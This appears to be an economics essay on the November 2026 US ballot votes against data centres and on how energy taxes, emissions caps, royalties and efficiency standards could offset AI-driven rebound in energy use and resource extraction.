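On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, including 21 measures in Ohio. The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 GW, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

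The ballot measures restricted data centre construction in different ways, according to CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Edgewater, Florida, voted for an outright ban. The measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, proposed requiring voter approval for any project above $450 million on a former car factory site, where a developer wanted to build an 800 MW data centre (Ballotpedia, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes the successful measures as bans or halts to all planned facilities, which seems too broad.

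State governments could have a larger effect. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data centre permits, but lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned for a moratorium. New projects would have to wait for state legislation on property rights, air quality, power and water, which could pass by mid-2027. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45% of planned American capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres. Developers could wait or build elsewhere, so not all of that capacity would be lost.

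In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Mahoney reports that voters were worried about utility bills, water and air pollution, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also lists local control as a concern. Few of these concerns are about the world's total use of fuel or metal. If bills are the main problem, rules that make data centres pay for their own grid upgrades could weaken the opposition, and electricity use would then grow faster.

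Such bans are also a poor way to reduce extraction. Even if gas supplied all the extra electricity that data centres are expected to need by 2030, stopping that growth worldwide would save fossil fuels equal to only about 0.7% of current use. A shortage of computing could save more fuel by slowing the economic growth that AI causes. But it could also delay AI's energy savings, and companies would probably use the scarce computing for the most profitable work, including oil exploration.

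### Energy taxes that offset rebound

A tax can prevent direct rebound by keeping the service as expensive as it was before. If efficiency rises by 25%, each unit of energy provides 25% more heating or driving. A tax that raises the energy price by 25% then keeps the price of the service constant, so people have no financial reason to use more, and energy use falls by the full 20% (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). Without the tax, and with a demand elasticity of 0.5, energy use would fall by only 11%.

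The tax may have to be larger than 25%, because lower demand also reduces the price producers receive. With a supply elasticity of 1, a 20% fall in energy use lowers that price by 20%. Raising the price users pay by 25% then requires a tax equal to 45% of the original price. The tax also takes away the money households would have saved on energy and spent on other goods. If the government spends the revenue or hands it back, some of this indirect rebound returns.

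The energy tax needed to stop AI's labour savings from raising energy use is much smaller than the one needed to keep products at their old price. In the earlier example, a 10% fall in labour costs made a product 3% cheaper and raised energy use by 1.2%. If energy is 5% of the firm's costs, its price would have to rise by about 60% to return the product to its old price. But a rise of about 3% is enough to stop the firm's energy use from growing, because the firm also uses less energy per unit when energy is more expensive.

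*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) describes a simulation in which every industry becomes 5% more energy-efficient. Energy use falls by 3.5% in the short run but only 2.5% in the long run, so the rebound grows from 30% to 50%. The simulation did not include a tax. If a 10% rise in the energy price reduces total energy use by 5%, a rise of about 5% would recover the 2.5% saving lost to rebound in the long run. If the 10% rise reduces energy use by only 2.5%, the price would have to rise by about 10%.

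A carbon tax would hardly change how much people use AI. Kunkel and colleagues say that carbon prices have been too low to encourage sustainable practices in AI, and that a single prompt has almost no environmental impact. Even a fairly high price of $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide would add about 4 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from an efficient gas power station. An agent task that uses 50 watt-hours would cost a fifth of a cent more. The total cost of running an AI data centre would rise by less than 4%, because electricity is a small part of that cost.

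The tax could still change where the electricity comes from. At 4 cents a kilowatt-hour, half the 8-cent electricity price assumed earlier, it could easily make wind, solar or nuclear power cheaper than gas. Data centres might then use nearly as much electricity but much less fuel.

A tax on emissions is usually better than a tax on fuel for reducing emissions. *General Equilibrium Theory for Climate Change* (2023) gives the example of a coal power station that captures its carbon dioxide. Capturing the gas takes electricity, so the station has to burn more coal. A tax on coal therefore makes carbon capture more expensive, even though capture reduces emissions. But a fuel tax is more direct if the aim is to leave coal in the ground.

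*General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) models a government that buys carbon offsets, paying companies to cut their emissions. In the model, these payments can raise total emissions because they change prices across the economy and lead to more pollution elsewhere. A pollution tax works differently because it makes polluting products more expensive.

At least 37 American states subsidised data centres through tax incentives in late 2025, according to the IEA. Texas's sales tax exemption could cost the state about $3.3 billion, as Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Since equipment makes up most of an AI data centre's cost, ending such an exemption could raise AI's price more than a modest carbon tax would.

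### How a cap fixes the total

Under an emissions cap, a government sets a limit on companies' total emissions and issues that many permits, which companies can trade. If AI helps a steelworks save coal, the steelworks can sell its spare permits to a power station, which then emits more. Total emissions stay the same, and the saving lowers the permit price. As at the 100 MW data centre, the rebound is 100% but backfire is impossible.

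Under an emissions cap, an efficiency gain reduces emissions further only if the government lowers the cap or companies no longer need all the permits. The European Union has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. After the 2008 financial crisis, companies needed fewer permits than governments had issued, so the cap did little to limit emissions, and the permit price fell from almost €30 a tonne to below €5 in 2013.

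*General Equilibrium Theory for Climate Change* proves that, in its model, a suitable emissions tax can produce any outcome that a quota can, and vice versa. In practice, a government has to set the tax or quota before it knows how fast AI will make the economy grow.

The extraction rule shows how much this matters. A tax on extraction has the opposite effect to a cost saving, so the tax needed to keep output constant is

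tax = k + g ÷ ed

where k is the cost saving and g the growth in demand, as before, and ed is the elasticity of demand. If k and g are both 10% and ed is 0.4, the tax has to be 35% of the original price. The table compares this tax with a cap at the current level of output, using a supply elasticity of 1.

| Growth in demand | Change in output without a policy | With a 35% tax | With a cap | Permit price under the cap |
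|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.9% | −7.1% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | +10.0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 20% | +17.1% | +7.1% | 0% | 60% |

If growth is faster than the government expected, extraction rises under a tax, while the permit price rises under a cap. A government that mainly wants to limit extraction should prefer a cap, and one that worries more about sudden price rises should prefer a tax. A government can also combine the two by selling extra permits once the price reaches a certain level, though total extraction is then no longer fixed.

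An emissions cap does not limit metal mining. Companies may meet it by building solar panels, batteries and power lines, all of which need metal. A separate cap on copper would slow the switch away from fossil fuels, so a government that wants less of both fuel and metal might have to accept slower growth in electricity use.

With the tenfold growth considered in the previous section and a demand elasticity of 0.4, a cap that held extraction constant would raise the price about 300-fold. Fossil fuel prices would not rise nearly that far, because buyers would switch to solar or nuclear power. Some uses of copper have no good substitute, so a strict cap on copper would be far more costly than one on fossil fuels.

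### When only some countries act

If some countries use less oil, the world price falls and others use more. If they extract less oil, the price rises and other producers extract more. Suppose the participating countries account for a share w of the world's oil use, and they fix their own use with a cap. The share of their cut that other buyers offset is

(1 − w) × ed ÷ [es + (1 − w) × ed]

where es is the elasticity of supply. If they limit extraction instead, and w is their share of world production, other producers offset

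(1 − w) × es ÷ [ed + (1 − w) × es]

The table uses elasticities of 1 for oil supply and 0.2 for demand.

| Participating countries' share of the market | Offset if they cap oil use | Offset if they limit oil extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 80% |
| 50% | 9% | 71% |
| 80% | 4% | 50% |

Limits on extraction are offset more than limits on oil use because other oil companies respond to price more strongly than drivers do. If the same countries cut their oil use and extraction by equal amounts, the world price would not change, so neither offset would occur. A group of countries that produces and consumes a lot of oil could therefore achieve more by combining the policies.

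The table leaves out companies that move abroad. Kunkel and colleagues warn that AI providers could avoid carbon prices by using data centres in other regions. They propose extending carbon border charges to computer hardware and digital services. These charges make importers pay for emissions from producing goods abroad. Hardware would be easier to cover than services, because customs officers can inspect a shipment of servers, while a chatbot provider can switch to another data centre within seconds.

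Singapore's experience suggests that limits in one country might shift construction to its neighbours. According to the IEA, Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and is now accepting proposals for another 200 MW. Developers have proposed more than 6 GW in Southeast Asia, and neighbouring Malaysia is a main source of the growth. Malaysia also offers tax incentives, so Singapore's pause does not explain all of Malaysia's growth.

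### Royalties, supply restrictions and efficiency standards

Mining and oil companies pay royalties to the owner of the resource, often the state, for what they extract. Under the extraction rule, a royalty of $2.50 a barrel cancels the effect of a cost saving of $2.50 a barrel. A state could therefore collect the money that AI saves at deepwater oil fields and prevent the extra output. This would work fully only if other oil-producing countries did the same, since their companies would otherwise produce more.

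A tax on profits would limit extraction much less. If a barrel sells for $61 and costs $25 to develop and produce, a company paying a 50% profits tax still keeps $18 and has good reason to drill. A royalty, however, can make a barely profitable well not worth drilling.

Governments can also refuse new drilling or mining licences. This gives more certainty than a royalty that a particular deposit will stay in the ground, but existing wells and mines keep operating. It also raises the price of the resource, and much of the benefit goes to companies that already have licences, whereas royalty revenue goes to the state.

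Efficiency standards reduce the energy needed for a service but don't limit how much of it people use. *Driving Reductions in Emissions* (2024) models Saudi fuel economy standards with and without a 10% rebound, which it describes as a possible worst case because fuel is cheaper in Saudi Arabia than in the United States. In a scenario where new cars become 3% more efficient each year, the rebound made only a minor difference to fuel use. Most of the saving would remain, but fuel use could still grow if people bought more cars.

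Standards can also limit the energy that AI data centres use for cooling. This would save power at sites with spare capacity, but a site with a full grid connection would use the saving for more computing. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) calls for environmental assessments before large-scale deployment or major expansion of AI infrastructure. Regulators would weigh the social benefits against the environmental harm. This could stop some harmful projects, but it would not cap total resource use, which could still grow even if every project passed on its own merits.

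Kunkel and colleagues would also make AI companies report the environmental effects of what their customers do with AI. An AI company that sells drilling software would have to report some of the effects of the extra oil its customers extract. Reporting could discourage such sales, but oil companies could turn to other suppliers or write their own software.

### Whether rebound is worth preventing

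The strongest economic objection to these policies is that rebound makes people better off. If a poor family insulates its home and then heats it to 18°C instead of 15°C, the extra warmth is part of the benefit. *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* (2026) attributes the social cost of such an investment to the harm energy use does to others, such as pollution.

Suppose each kilowatt-hour of electricity costs a family 20 cents and causes 5 cents of harm to other people. The family gets a new heater that provides twice as much warmth per kilowatt-hour. It was willing to pay 20 cents for half that warmth, so the first kilowatt-hour it uses for extra warmth is worth about 40 cents to it. It keeps adding warmth until another kilowatt-hour is worth only the 20 cents it costs. On average, the family gains roughly 10 cents from each extra kilowatt-hour after paying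 for it, which is more than the 5 cents of harm.

The rebound does more harm than good only in its last part, where the family gains less than 5 cents. A 5-cent tax would prevent that part and leave the rest. By this reasoning, governments should charge for the damage that resource use causes instead of trying to eliminate rebound. The 25% price rise in the earlier example could be too high or too low, depending on how large the damage is. Damage from mining is harder to price than damage from carbon emissions because it depends heavily on the site.

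Higher energy prices are hardest on people who can't afford efficient equipment. Suppose a poor household earns £20,000 and spends £1,600 on energy, while a rich one earns £80,000 and spends £2,400. If neither changes its energy use, a tax that raises prices by 25% costs the poor household £400, or 2% of its income, and the rich one £600, or 0.75%. If the government divides the £1,000 in revenue equally between them, each gets £500 and the poor household ends up £100 better off. A poor family in a badly insulated house could still lose money, so some of the revenue might be better spent on insulation. Sharing revenue within rich countries would not help poor countries, whose people use far less energy and have more to gain from using more.

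Such policies also have to survive elections. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later. The 2026 ballot measures are only weak evidence that voters would support energy taxes, since many people opposed data centres for fear of higher bills. Companies will also spend more on getting a cap raised as the capped resource becomes more valuable. President Trump had already defended the data centre industry before the midterms (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). Regular payments to households could help a policy last by giving many voters a reason to keep it.

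AI could make a cap cheaper to meet. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could reduce energy demand by 3% by 2035. With a demand elasticity of 0.4, that would lower the price needed to keep energy use under a cap by about 7.5%. But AI-driven growth could increase energy demand by 1 to 4%, according to the agency's summary, which would raise the price by about 2.5 to 10%. The energy savings could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of growth. Direct rebound would also reduce the savings, and firms may not adopt AI widely enough to achieve them. The IEA expects energy policies and technologies to affect energy demand much more than AI-driven growth does.
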